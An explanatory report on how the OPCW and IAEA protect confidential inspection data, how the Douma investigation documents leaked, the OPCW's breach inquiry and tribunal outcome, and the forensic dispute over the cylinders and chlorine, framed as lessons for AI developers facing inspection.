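# Confidentiality breaches and leaks at the OPCW and the IAEA, and what they mean for AI firms

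## What inspectors learn and the rules that protect it

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, send inspectors to check that states keep their treaty promises not to make chemical and nuclear weapons. Inspectors have to see things their hosts would rather keep private, such as the layout of a factory or the amount of enriched uranium in a store, and both bodies promise to protect what they learn. On several occasions protected information has got out anyway, or a government has said that it did. People who want international inspection of AI developers often point to these two bodies as examples to follow. A developer that let inspectors in would worry about its own secrets, above all its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model and that let anyone who copies them run it.

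### What the two inspectorates hold

The OPCW oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 that bans chemical weapons and obliges its members to declare and destroy any they have. Its permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, inspect former weapons sites and ordinary chemical plants whose products or ingredients could be used in a weapons programme. Governments first submit declarations listing the relevant chemicals and facilities. On site, inspectors may see plans and photographs of the plant, process flow diagrams and operating parameters, the analysis of samples, and lists of customers with the quantities sold to each. They may interview plant staff with a representative of the host state in the room. The OPCW also investigates alleged attacks. In 2014 it set up the Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Syria. The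 FFM interviewed witnesses and gathered samples, and its investigation of an alleged attack in the town of Douma later led to the best-known leak in the organisation's history.

The IAEA uses inspections, accounting and monitoring, together called safeguards, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. According to the Director General's yearly report, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 191 states had safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025. Of these, 144 also had an additional protocol, under which a state declares more and opens more places to inspectors. States send in accounting reports on their nuclear material, questionnaires on the design of each facility and declarations under the protocol. Inspectors take samples, fit seals, and install cameras and radiation sensors, some of which transmit data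 to the agency's offices. Analysts add satellite images and trade data. The samples go to the agency's own laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, or to others in a network with members in thirteen countries and the European Commission, so people outside the agency handle a good deal of sensitive material before anyone writes a report.

### The OPCW's rules

The Convention requires the OPCW to inspect in the least intrusive manner that still achieves the inspection's purpose. The treaty's Confidentiality Annex (formally the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*) limits the organisation to the minimum information it needs. Detailed procedures are in a separate Policy on Confidentiality, which member states adopted in 1997 and which is cited here as amended (OPCW, 2017). The policy defines information broadly enough to include samples, dust on a filter and anything an inspector's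 clothes might carry off the site.

Information counts as confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the Director-General judges that disclosure could damage that state or the working of the Convention. It then receives one of three classifications, based on how much harm disclosure would do.

| Classification | Harm from unauthorised disclosure | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Prejudice to the Convention or to the interests of a state, company or person | Routine confidential letters, internal working documents, general reports on verification |
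| OPCW Protected | Substantial damage to the same interests | Inspection reports and plans, unpublished details of production processes |
| OPCW Highly Protected | Serious damage, including to national security or commercial secrecy | Samples and their analysis, flow diagrams, site photographs, customer lists |

A state chooses which of the three classifications its declarations receive. Even a paper with no classification stays within the organisation and its member governments until someone with authority clears it for release.

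A document's classification determines how people must handle it. Under the need-to-know rule, staff may see protected information only if their duties require it, whatever their rank. The Secretariat must tell a state at least thirty days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that state. Staff must log who has opened a file and when. To copy a Highly Protected document, an employee normally needs the recorded consent of a second, senior person, and each copy carries a number.

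Suppose an inspector at a pesticide plant asks for a process flow diagram. The host state may already have pointed out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection, as the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows. If the state shows the diagram, it can classify it, and if it doesn't, the inspector must treat the diagram as Highly Protected. In most inspections, the team can read the diagram at the plant and hand it back. If the inspector notices an unrelated new product, he may not record it or tell anyone, even colleagues. The team can clean its instruments or change clothes before leaving, and as a last resort it leaves an instrument behind.

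A host state may not use confidentiality to conceal a violation. If the inspection team maintains, after full consultation, that a fact is relevant to compliance, the state cannot keep it out of the preliminary findings.

Protected information also leaves the Secretariat lawfully. Member states joined the Convention to be sure that the others obey it, so the Secretariat must routinely give all of them the data they need for that assurance, whatever its classification. OPCW policy treats every member as automatically having a need to know this data. A receiving government should protect the data at least as well as its own comparable secrets, and on request it must explain how it does so and name the people who have received it. The OPCW has no right to check these answers by inspecting a foreign ministry.

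Each OPCW employee signs a secrecy agreement, which under the Confidentiality Annex covers their employment and the five years after it. A separate clause, with no time limit, forbids staff to disclose confidential information after their duties end. The Director-General can censure a former employee in writing, bar them from working for the OPCW again, or take away financial entitlements such as those from its Provident Fund. Prosecution is harder because OPCW staff have legal immunity for their official acts, and the Director-General considers lifting it only for a serious breach, after establishing who was responsible and that damage followed.

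The policy's definition of a breach includes any unauthorised disclosure of OPCW information to a person, government or private body, whatever the motive or result. Motive and damage affect only how severe the breach is. The procedures make no exception for an employee who discloses information because they believe the public ought to know it.

When a state alleges a breach, the Director-General must investigate. A state that finds the result unsatisfactory can ask for the case to go to the Confidentiality Commission, which has twenty members, four from each of five regions. Member states nominate them, and the Conference of the States Parties, the meeting of all member states, appoints them for two-year terms. They serve in a personal capacity, for no more than three terms in a row. The OPCW list for the term that ended in April 2025 included a Russian, a Ukrainian, an Iranian and a Briton.

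The Commission can hear a dispute between a member state and the OPCW, a dispute between two states if both choose to use it, or a dispute that the Conference refers to it. A company can bring a dispute only through its government. The Commission tries to mediate first, and if that fails it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. Two states can agree in advance to accept its arbitration as binding, but the rules don't offer this option for disputes between a state and the OPCW. The rules also don't settle whether anyone pays for the damage.

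### The IAEA's rules

The IAEA's rules are spread over more documents. Iran quoted the main ones in a letter of complaint to the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, which the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021) reproduces in full. The clauses are official texts, but the interpretation is Iran's, and Iran had an obvious interest in the outcome.

The oldest rule is Article VII.F of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, which forbids the Director General and staff to disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" learned through their official duties. Staff Regulation 1.06 extends this duty indefinitely after employment ends. It also forbids staff, at any time, to publish anything based on such information without the Director General's written approval.

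Each state's safeguards agreement also has its own confidentiality clause. Iran's follows the IAEA's model for states without nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it can serve as an example of many others. Article 5(a) requires the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets and other confidential information. Article 5(b)(i) is much stricter and forbids the agency to publish, or communicate to any state, organisation or person, any information it obtains in carrying out the agreement. As an exception, "specific information" may go to the Board of Governors, the 35 member states that oversee the agency, and to staff who need it for their safeguards duties, "but only to the extent necessary" for the IAEA to meet its responsibilities under the agreement. Article 5(b)(ii) lets the agency publish summarised information on nuclear material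 if the Board so decides and the states directly concerned agree.

The exception for the Board is large because the Board consists of governments. Once the Director General reports how many kilograms of uranium a plant holds at a given enrichment, every state on the Board lawfully has the figure. Without such reports, the Board could not judge whether a country was keeping its agreement, and the inspections would have little point.

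Iran holds that reports giving quantities in grams, or describing how its facilities are built and run, go far beyond the "necessary" detail that Article 5 allows. It also holds that nobody may publish a report on its programme without its consent, and that the agency should mark every such report confidential. The IAEA marks them "restricted distribution", meaning for member states only. Unlike the OPCW's Restricted, this is not a secrecy classification. Iran has a good case on publication, because Article 5 requires the consent of the state concerned even for a summary. Its case on detail is weaker, because "to the extent necessary" calls for a judgement and the clause does not give that judgement to the inspected state.

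Iran's agreement has other protections that resemble the OPCW's. The agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If Iran regards design information as particularly sensitive, it can insist that inspectors read it on Iranian premises and take no copy away.

The additional protocol required states to reveal more and promised stronger protection for their information. Article 7 provides for managed access, which lets inspectors check compliance without seeing unrelated secrets. Article 15 obliges the agency to maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure, with principles for handling confidential information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for breaches or alleged breaches.

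The committee that drafted the model protocol assumed that the Board would adopt such a regime before the protocol or together with it. In March 1997 the Board endorsed one, set out in GOV/2897, and asked for more detail. A group of experts reviewed a draft supplement that November, and the Board then adopted it as GOV/2959. Under the two documents, a state can ask the agency to classify a particular paper as safeguards confidential, and nobody may then declassify it without that state's consent.

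The IAEA describes the regime's main elements as classification, need-to-know access, and several layers of security controls. It runs one network connected to the internet for general use and a separate one without internet access for more highly classified information. The agency trains staff in security and tests whether the training works. The system is similar in substance to the OPCW's.

The two bodies differ more in what a state can do when it thinks the rules have failed. The IAEA had no counterpart to the OPCW's Confidentiality Commission when Iran wrote its letter, and Iran asked Grossi to consider creating one on the same model.

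### Four ways information gets out

A breach of confidentiality is a disclosure of protected information to anyone not authorised to have it, whether or not it is published. Such information can leave an inspectorate by four routes. Only the first two are leaks in the strict sense, because a leak requires someone with lawful access.

- *Staff leak.* An inspector, analyst or other employee, serving or former, gives protected information to someone with no right to it. An inspector who has left the OPCW might, for instance, hand a journalist a draft report that he kept on a memory stick.
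- *State leak.* A government that lawfully received the information passes it on. A diplomat whose country sits on the Board of Governors might photograph a report on another country's enrichment plant and send the pictures to a news agency the same afternoon.
- *Theft.* An outsider without lawful access takes the information. An intelligence service might break into the computers of a laboratory that analyses samples for the inspectorate and copy the results from a rival's plant.
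- *Alleged deliberate sharing.* A state or company accuses the inspectorate itself of handing over protected information on purpose. After an air raid on one of its nuclear sites, a government might claim that the IAEA had given the attackers the floor plans.

The rules are easiest to enforce against staff who leak, because the inspectorate employs, or once employed, the person responsible. When a member state leaks, the OPCW can investigate, but it must first work out which of its many member governments was the source. It can then attribute the breach to that state and take the matter to its Executive Council, but it cannot discipline a diplomat. Secrecy agreements do not help against theft, so protection depends on locks, network security and guards, including those at outside laboratories.

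Under the OPCW policy, the Director-General is directly responsible for every breach investigation, so a state that accuses the leadership of deliberately sharing confidential information must first complain to the leadership. The state can then go to the Confidentiality Commission, whose members may not hold any other office in the organisation or have financial ties to it. The IAEA had no comparable body to hear accusations against it in 2021, when Iran asked for one.

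## How internal documents on the Douma attack left the OPCW

On 7 April 2018, during a Syrian government offensive against Douma, an opposition-held town outside Damascus, dozens of people died in what looked like a gas attack. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* puts the number at 43. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites the same month. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) reached Syria in mid-April and made five deployments by October, visiting sites, collecting samples and interviewing victims and witnesses. Late in the year it consulted three outside experts in mechanical engineering, ballistics and metallurgy. The OPCW's *Douma* page dates the interim report to 6 July 2018 and the final report to 1 March 2019. In the final report, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic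 chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. Syria and Russia maintained that rebels had staged the scene. Their supporters cited internal papers that began to leak ten weeks after the final report, though whether the papers support that claim is disputed.

### The engineering assessment

On or about 13 May 2019, "Engineering Assessment of Two Cylinders Observed at the Douma Incident" appeared on the website of the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, which disputed the case against the Syrian government. The fifteen-page paper was dated 27 February 2019, two days before the final report came out. Its author, Ian Henderson, a South African engineer and OPCW inspector, had studied two yellow gas cylinders from Douma, one lying on a bed below a hole in a roof and the other on a rooftop patio. He thought they had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft.

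The final report did not mention Henderson's study. Brian Whitaker, a critic of those who deny the attack, followed the OPCW's explanations in *Leaked OPCW documents* on his Middle East website, Al-Bab. The press office first said that Henderson had never belonged to the FFM. The organisation later said that it had considered his paper, but that the paper hinted at who was responsible, a question outside the FFM's mandate, and that Henderson had therefore agreed to pass it to the new Investigation and Identification Team, whose job was to name perpetrators.

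Two days after the paper appeared online, the OPCW suspended Henderson, whose contract was about to end, and had him escorted out of its headquarters.

He had already complained internally. In a memo of 14 March 2019 to the Director-General, Fernando Arias, he wrote that about twenty inspectors had expressed concern, and that the final report did not reflect the views of everyone who had gone to Douma. Brendan Whelan, a former colleague, also complained to Arias. Whelan, an Irish chemist, had been the main author of the first draft of the interim report and had left the OPCW at the end of August 2018, when his contract ran out. According to Whelan (2026), he wrote to Arias in March and April 2019 and asked for a private meeting. He writes that Arias replied on 7 June, after the leak, but addressed none of his concerns and reminded him of his secrecy agreement.

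Someone may have passed Henderson's assessment to Russia, an OPCW member state, more than two weeks before it appeared online. On 26 April 2019 Russia sent the OPCW a letter criticising its reporting on Douma, and Whitaker, in Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria* (2026), finds the letter's points about the cylinders remarkably similar to Henderson's. The evidence is thin, because Russian engineers could have looked at the same photographs and made the same objections.

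### The WikiLeaks documents

In October 2019 a man using the name "Alex" gave a private presentation in Brussels. He said he had emails, text messages and suppressed drafts showing that the OPCW had manipulated the Douma investigation. The Courage Foundation, an organisation close to WikiLeaks, arranged the event and chose the panel that heard him, which included WikiLeaks's editor-in-chief. Two journalists also attended. The OPCW's first Director-General, José Bustani, did not attend but endorsed the evidence after a briefing. Whitaker identifies Alex as Whelan in Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious*, an online book about the affair. Early reports had described Alex as responsible for collecting samples at the scene, which does not quite fit Whelan, who planned the sampling from Damascus and never went to Douma.

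WikiLeaks posted the first document about a month later, and nine more by the middle of January 2020.

| Posted | Documents |
|---|---|
| 23 November 2019 | Email of 22 June 2018 to the Director-General's chief of cabinet, objecting to management's redraft of the interim report |
| 14 December 2019 | First draft of the interim report (about 115 pages with annexes); management's redraft (34 pages); emails of early July 2018 between team members and their leader; Henderson's memo of 14 March 2019; email of 20 May 2019 protesting at his suspension |
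| By mid-January 2020 | Account of a meeting with toxicologists on 6 June 2018; emails about that account; emails about Henderson's report; a reminder to staff on information security |

Whelan wrote the email of 22 June 2018. He also wrote the account of the toxicologists' meeting, which nobody had minuted, from memory and notes. On 20 August, days before he left the OPCW, he sent it to the three colleagues who had attended.

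Nobody has publicly established who gave these papers to WikiLeaks. The investigative website Bellingcat considered in *The OPCW Douma Leaks Part 1* (2020) whether Russia might have hacked the documents and invented Alex to cover the theft. It judged this very unlikely, since several people said they had met Alex, and it thought the documents genuine. Bellingcat also noticed that the internal FFM emails stopped at 30 August 2018, six months before the final report. It suggested that WikiLeaks either had nothing later or was holding back emails that did not help Alex's case. A simpler explanation is that the source lost access to the team's email at the end of August, when Whelan left. But this cannot account for Henderson's memo, written more than six months later, so at least one paper must have originally come from someone who was still inside the OPCW in March 2019. Henderson is an obvious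 candidate, but so is anyone in the Director-General's office who handled the memo.

In 2020, Henderson put his case to a United Nations meeting. According to the summary circulated by the United Nations (2020), he rejected the label of whistleblower and said he still held the OPCW in the highest regard. Five days after the OPCW published the results of its inquiry, Maté (2020) reported on further internal documents in *New Leaks Shatter OPCW’s Attacks on Douma Whistleblowers*. Aaron Maté writes for The Grayzone, a site that has campaigned for the two inspectors. The Grayzone also obtained an email from a third former official, who had held a senior post and, Consortium News reported, blamed outside pressure and possible threats to their family for their silence. Another official, quoted in *New OPCW whistleblower slams 'abhorrent mistreatment' of Douma investigators*, wrote of being frightened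 into silence but gave no details. Both officials are anonymous, which makes their accounts hard to check.

### The OPCW's inquiry

After a preliminary enquiry, Arias opened an investigation in July 2019, led by the Deputy Director-General. The OPCW issued its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) on 6 February 2020 as S/1839/2020. In remarks to member states that day (OPCW, 2020), the Deputy Director-General said that two experienced outside investigators had assisted him. They interviewed 29 people, including current staff, former staff and outsiders, and taped the formal interviews where the witness agreed. They also reviewed documents and email records and forensically analysed a USB drive.

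The OPCW called the investigation independent. The two outsiders were independent, but the official in charge was Arias's deputy, and Arias had received both suspects' complaints about the Douma report. Under the confidentiality policy, Arias could not simply have handed the investigation to somebody else.

In the report, Henderson is Inspector A and Whelan is Inspector B. The OPCW withheld their names to protect their identities, though both were already widely known. Whelan complained to Arias that Arias's public statements had left plenty of clues to who Inspector B was.

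**Inspector A.** The investigators traced the engineering assessment to July 2018, when Henderson, without permission, contacted companies about a study of the cylinders. The FFM's team leader told him to stop approaching outsiders. In August he engaged professors at a university anyway and told them that the OPCW was officially commissioning their work. In September he obtained written authorisation from a senior official who did not know about the team leader's instruction, and assured that official that the university would get only open-source material. He met the professors twice abroad while on leave, and at his request they wrote to his personal Gmail account. He used their report on one of the two cylinders in drafting his own assessment.

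Henderson also gave the professors a USB drive. He said it contained only public information, but the forensic analysis showed that it held documents and images that were Highly Protected, the OPCW's top classification, when he handed it over. Other papers he gave them contained confidential information too. He later showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to know what was in it.

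The drive is the best evidence in the report because it does not depend on anyone's memory or motives. The investigators did not explain how Highly Protected files got onto it despite the OPCW's rules on copying and logging. Henderson had lawful access because his superiors had assigned him to inventory the Highly Protected information on the cylinders. Either the controls on copying failed or he found a way around them, and a company that relied on the same controls would want to know which.

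Henderson gave a different account of the study in his memo. He wrote that he had been assigned to analyse the cylinders' ballistics, that he was the best qualified person to do it, and that colleagues then shut him out without explanation. According to the memo, the Director of the Inspectorate approved his use of outside engineers. Whitaker sees no reason to doubt the approval and adds that the OPCW paid for the universities' help. The investigators agreed that written approval existed but found that Henderson had got it by misleading the official who gave it. That official's permission would not have covered the Highly Protected files in any case.

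The two sides also disagree about whether he belonged to the FFM. The investigators found that he was not on the FFM's list of members, that he had played a minor supporting role from the Damascus command post, and that he had not seen the later interviews, laboratory results and expert studies. The leaked email of 20 May 2019 describes him as a member of the team, and its only engineer, who went to Douma three times. Whether he was a member affects what he had a need to know after the team leader told him to stop, but membership would not have entitled him to give files to a university.

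The findings on Whelan ("Inspector B") concern what he did after leaving the OPCW. The investigators concluded that he kept approaching staff to discuss Highly Protected information about Douma, including some who had no need to know it. As late as August 2019 he was trying to persuade members of the organisation to join him in challenging the final report. He knew of Henderson's assessment before it was published, although Henderson finished it almost six months after Whelan left. A month before its publication, Whelan pointed a member of staff to an article criticising the OPCW on the website that later published the assessment.

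These are much smaller disclosures than handing files to a university. The people he spoke to were OPCW staff with the same secrecy obligations he had, but the disclosures still count as breaches under the policy.

The investigators found insufficient evidence that either man had sent the assessment to the Working Group. Henderson told OPCW officials that its appearance online had surprised him but that he was glad the information was public. He admitted distributing it but refused to say to whom. At least seven colleagues and several professors had seen it or its drafts, so the leak could have come from many people.

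Neither man took part in the inquiry. Henderson declined an interview and did not answer an invitation to come to The Hague, at the OPCW's expense, to comment on the draft report. Whitaker reports that Whelan responded to the interview request with questions and demands about the investigation's procedure and scope. Whelan then set conditions for reviewing the draft, which the OPCW rejected as inconsistent with its procedures.

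The inquiry's largest gap is the WikiLeaks material. Arias had opened the inquiry because of Henderson's assessment, and its published findings do not cover the Brussels presentation or any of the ten WikiLeaks documents, although both came while the investigators were still working. The OPCW has therefore accounted for at most one document, and it has not explained the last step in how that document reached the public.

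When Arias presented the results to member states, he said the two men "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence". The report calls their breaches deliberate, premeditated and serious. The harm it cites is that others used the assessment to question the OPCW's competence and credibility. It does not claim that the leak endangered a witness or exposed a company's secrets.

### Remedies and penalties

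When it released the report, the OPCW announced that all staff would have to take a new confidentiality course and confirm each year that they understood their obligations. The Secretariat would also review its rules, comparing the confidentiality policy and its accompanying manual with practice at six other international organisations, and consider adding duties to the staff Code of Conduct. It set no deadlines. Neither Whitaker nor Whelan, both writing about the aftermath in 2026, reports whether the course or the reviews went ahead.

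The training was poorly suited to this case. The FFM's team leader had told Henderson not to approach outsiders. Whelan had been the Douma mission's confidentiality officer in Damascus, so he presumably knew the rules better than most of his colleagues. Both had signed secrecy agreements. According to the investigators, they broke the rules because they thought the OPCW was getting Douma wrong. A yearly form would probably not have stopped them. Tighter controls on copying files to portable drives might have done more, but none were announced.

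The OPCW censured both men in 2020 and barred Whelan from working there again. Arab News' *Russian denials of Syria chemical attack undermined by inquiry* reported at the time that they might face legal action. The later accounts mention no prosecution of either man. The Director-General would probably have had to waive their immunity for official acts before they could be prosecuted.

Whelan challenged his censure before the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization in Geneva, which hears employment disputes between international bodies and their staff. The tribunal ruled in his favour in Judgment 5122, issued around November 2025, but the ruling drew little attention until the end of April 2026. It set aside the OPCW's 2020 and 2022 decisions against him. According to Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated*, the tribunal found that the organisation had punished him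 without properly informing him of the charges. It awarded him €20,000 in moral damages, which compensate for non-financial harm, and €2,000 in costs. He had originally asked for €350,000.

Kevork Almassian, who supports Whelan, and Whitaker, who does not, agree that the tribunal ruled on procedure and not on the Douma evidence. The ruling makes Whelan's conduct during the inquiry look more reasonable, since he had been asking about the scope of a case that the OPCW had not properly explained to him, but it does not clear him of disclosing protected information. Whelan says that the OPCW sanctioned him for supposedly contributing to the leak of the assessment, but the published report had found insufficient evidence that he sent it to the website. Its findings against him concern his contacts with staff.

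The lawsuit also revealed more about the Douma investigation than the OPCW had intended. In arguing that Whelan had broken the rules, the OPCW objected to his two letters to Arias because they contained Highly Protected information from toxicologists that the final report had left out. *‘Highly Protected’* (2026), Transcend Media Service's reprint of an article by Maté, treats this as an admission of censorship. More narrowly, the objection shows that the OPCW applied a former employee's duty of secrecy even to letters he had sent to its own Director-General.

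In August 2019, Whelan had emailed two former colleagues asking them to help bring the toxicologists' views to Arias. He also learned from the OPCW's filings that they had forwarded his email to the chief of cabinet, who replied that "DG's instructions are to not engage with this person". Whelan writes that the OPCW notified him the same day that he was a suspect. The investigation had been running since July, so the notice may already have been on its way, but the filings show that the Director-General's office had closed this internal route to Whelan.

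Sources differ on what the OPCW now has to withdraw. Maté reports that the tribunal ordered it to withdraw the decision against Whelan. Whitaker understands that the tribunal also appears to have wanted the 2020 investigation report withdrawn, because of flaws in the disciplinary procedure. When he wrote in May 2026, the report was still on the OPCW's website.

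## The dispute over what the Douma documents show

Much of the argument over the leaked papers concerns how the two cylinders reached the places where the FFM found them. One lay on the roof of a three-storey block of flats, at the edge of a hole in the concrete, and people had died in the rooms and on the stairs below. The other lay on a bed in an empty flat about 400 metres away, where the hole in the ceiling was not directly above the bed. If the cylinders fell from the sky, the Syrian government or its ally Russia dropped them, because the rebels who held Douma had no aircraft, but if people carried them in, somebody staged the scene.

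### How the cylinders got there

In simulations for Henderson's engineering assessment, a cylinder falling onto the rooftop from at least 500 metres broke right through the concrete. The real cylinder had stopped at the hole, so he concluded that somebody had probably placed it in an existing crater. At the flat, he could not find a way for the cylinder to pass through the hole with its valve unbroken, or to then bounce sideways onto the bed. He therefore thought it more likely that the cylinders at both buildings had been placed by hand.

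The FFM's three outside experts disagreed with Henderson. According to the OPCW, as reported by al-bab (2019), they came from three countries, worked independently and reached the same conclusions. The FFM's final report of 1 March 2019 followed their conclusion that falling cylinders could have caused the damage at both buildings. Syria later criticised the experts for not having visited Douma, as Henderson had. But according to al-bab, he used the same data as they did, so his visit explains little of the disagreement.

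The assumed height of the fall explains much more. Without air resistance, an object falling from a height *h* lands at a speed of √(2*gh*), where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. This gives about 99 metres per second from 500 metres and 59 from 175 metres. The slower cylinder lands with 35% of the energy of the faster one, and it may well break a roof without going through it. Bellingcat's *The OPCW Douma Leaks Part 2* (2020) called the 500-metre minimum the fundamental flaw in Henderson's work.

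The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT), the unit that names perpetrators, later came to the same view. In its report on Douma, the OPCW (2023) noted that Henderson had given no reason for choosing 500 metres. The IIT's experts thought that, from his own figures, he should at most have concluded that any aircraft was flying below 500 metres.

One of these experts, who had not worked on the case before, simulated almost 80,000 falls. A drop from about 175 metres gave an impact speed of 50 to 60 metres per second, which fitted the damage at both buildings. A small difference at release could explain why the rooftop cylinder landed nose-first and the other one nearly flat. In one pair of simulations, tilting the cylinder four degrees further as it left the helicopter turned a flat landing into a nose-first one.

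The IIT also compared the sizes of the cylinder and the hole above the bed because Henderson's conclusion relied partly on them, as Forensic Architecture, a London research group that reconstructs events from images, pointed out. The cylinder had a steel frame with fins and wheels. With the frame, it was 167.5 centimetres long, and the hole was 166. The impact bent the fins and tore the frame, which shortened it to about 150 centimetres and left enough room for the valve.

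The weakest part of the IIT's reconstruction is its account of how the cylinder ended up on the bed. The team's experts thought that the cylinder could have turned over as it came through the roof, hit the floor slowly and bounced onto the bed. Damage to a wardrobe and a shower unit fits this account, but the experts could only call it plausible. They added that the bed was as unlikely a resting place as any other spot in the room, which is a fair answer to anyone who finds the bed suspicious in itself.

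The theory that people placed the cylinders by hand has bigger problems. Each full cylinder with its frame weighed almost 300 kilograms. People would have had to carry one up several flights of stairs and through a narrow door or window onto the rooftop, then do much the same at another building, during heavy shelling and without anyone noticing. They would also have needed a suitable hole at each building. Russia suggested they made the holes with crowbars, but the steel bars in the concrete had not bent as they would have under hand tools. Dropping a cylinder from the taller building next to the flat would not have worked either, because it would have fallen at most 16 metres and landed at less than 18 metres per second, which is too slow.

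Russia's objection about altitude is better. Russia says that Syrian helicopters do not fly below 2,000 metres over towns because of the risk from ground fire, whereas the IIT put the helicopter below 1,000. The OPCW had suggested, in its report on a daytime attack at Ltamenah in 2017, that flying at about 4,000 metres would reduce that risk. The IIT replied that the Douma attack came after sunset and that pilots and military analysts considered flying below 1,000 metres well within the helicopters' capabilities. This shows that a crew could have flown that low, but not that crews normally did.

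### What Whelan objected to in the draft

Whelan complained about wording and omissions in the interim report of July 2018. His supporters have often overstated what the suppressed first draft contained. The draft stated that some symptoms did not fit chlorine. In a passage that Bellingcat (2020) reproduced, it suggested that either another, undetected chemical had poisoned the victims or "the fatalities resulted from a non-chemical-related incident", and stated that there was insufficient evidence to decide. "Alex", whom Whitaker identifies as Whelan, reportedly described this as a finding that no chemical attack had occurred, but the draft made no such finding.

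Management's redraft cut the main text from 30 pages to 16, excluding annexes, and the published version had 11. In his email of 22 June 2018, Whelan argued that leaving out connected facts had introduced "an unintended bias". The later charge, attributed to Alex, that the reports were "possibly fraudulent" was much stronger. Al-Bab compared Whelan's main objections with the final report, published eight months after his email.

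| Management's redraft | Whelan's objection | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| The cylinders "likely" released chlorine or a similar chemical | The evidence was insufficient | The cylinders were a "possible" source |
| Samples held "high levels" of chlorinated organic chemicals | Most levels were in parts per billion, some only 1 or 2 | Some levels were "raised" near the cylinders; no use of "high" |
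| A "reactive chlorine-containing chemical" | Technically wrong; it should be "a chemical containing reactive chlorine" | Used Whelan's phrase |
| Omitted the mismatch between symptoms and suspected chemical | The omission was misleading | The FFM could not link the symptoms to a specific chemical |
| Said little about the cylinders' position and damage | The omission was misleading | Discussed both, using the outside experts' studies |

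The argument over "reactive chlorine" matters because the term covers household bleach as well as chlorine gas, so it left open the possibility that somebody had used bleach to fake an attack.

Most of the material that management cut from the interim report therefore came back, and Whelan largely got his way on the disputed wording. One passage, which described how gas from the rooftop cylinder could have sunk through the stairwell, never came back. Nobody has explained the cut, but the passage strengthened the case for a chlorine attack, so managers who wanted to find Syria guilty would have had no reason to remove it.

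Whelan's side has a stronger complaint about the last days before publication. Four inspectors, including Henderson, had persuaded the FFM's leader, Sami Barrek, to mention that the chlorinated chemicals were present only in traces. On 5 July, the day before the report came out, Barrek removed the statement, writing that he wanted the same level of detail throughout the report. One colleague warned that some readers would now take the mere presence of the chemicals as proof of an attack. Another asked whether he was overruling the team. Barrek answered that most of the team supported him and that he could decide alone if he had to.

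A third colleague proposed a compromise and called the matter "a political wordsmithing situation, not purely technical". The published text stated that the FFM had found chlorinated chemicals without stating how little, which was a poor choice in a report that both sides would quote. According to the 2020 inquiry, however, Whelan had confirmed in writing that he and the other drafters agreed to the report as released. His supporters suggest that he may have meant the version agreed a few days earlier.

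### Whether it was chlorine

Whelan argued that trace levels of chlorinated organic chemicals prove nothing without a comparison. Alex told the journalist Jonathan Steele that these chemicals turn up in any environment, so the FFM needed to show much higher levels near the cylinders than elsewhere. He said that a colleague had seen the results and found the levels lower than he would expect in ordinary surroundings. Al-Bab notes that Alex published no figures to support this, and that the FFM did not appear to have taken comparison samples from other parts of Douma.

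By 2023 the OPCW had a partial answer. Chlorine gas disappears within hours, and the FFM reached the two buildings 14 and 18 days after the attack, so chemists had to look for compounds that the gas leaves behind. The IIT relied mainly on two sets of these markers:

- Chlorine reacts with phenols, compounds present in concrete, paint and fabric, by attaching chlorine atoms one at a time. Bleach can attach three, but chemists have not documented it attaching a fourth. Laboratories found the four-chlorine compound, tetrachlorophenol, at both buildings. It also occurs as an impurity in an old wood preservative, but the samples lacked the preservative's main ingredient.
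- Conifer wood from the basement of the block of flats and from the bed in the other building contained both bornyl chloride and trichlorophenol. Chlorine gas is the only single chemical that produces the two together, and scientists learned this only from the Douma investigation. Anyone faking the scene in April 2018 would not have known to produce them.

The IIT did have a control sample, which the FFM had taken 20 metres west of the building's entrance, and it contained no reportable chlorinated phenols. Concrete from across the street contained only the compounds with one or two chlorine atoms, while the most heavily chlorinated ones were close to the cylinder. This is the pattern Whelan had asked to see, though a single control sample is a weak basis for comparison with the rest of the town.

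Another weakness in the evidence is that the tetrachlorophenol at the block of flats where people died was found in a piece of concrete that somebody outside the OPCW had collected the day after the attack. The IIT reconstructed who had held the concrete from then until it reached a laboratory in July. FFM inspectors collected the samples containing tetrachlorophenol at the other building and the conifer wood at both, so the case for chlorine gas does not depend on that piece of concrete.

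The symptoms had seemed puzzling when the first draft was written. The IIT consulted a toxicologist new to the case, who was given anonymised accounts from 55 people. The dose seems to explain the symptoms. At 25 to 50 parts per million, chlorine takes three or four hours to fill the lungs with fluid, but above 400 parts per million it kills within minutes. The IIT estimated a concentration of at least 1,000 parts per million in the building. In two separate computer models, the gas reached lethal concentrations on every floor within three minutes, and escape from the third floor became almost certainly impossible after about twenty seconds.

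Many of the dead were on the first and second floors and the stairs. Local residents had learned to climb during chemical attacks because chlorine is heavier than air, but this time the source was on the roof.

The toxicologist found the accounts consistent with a rapid release of a high dose of chlorine, but the IIT conceded that none of the symptoms is exclusive to chlorine. The IIT also examined the claim that the victims were killed elsewhere and their bodies brought in. It saw no wounds in verified images. Bodies carried out early on 8 April were already stiff, which put the deaths no more than about 9 to 16 hours earlier. That range includes the afternoon before the attack, so stiffness alone cannot rule out staging.

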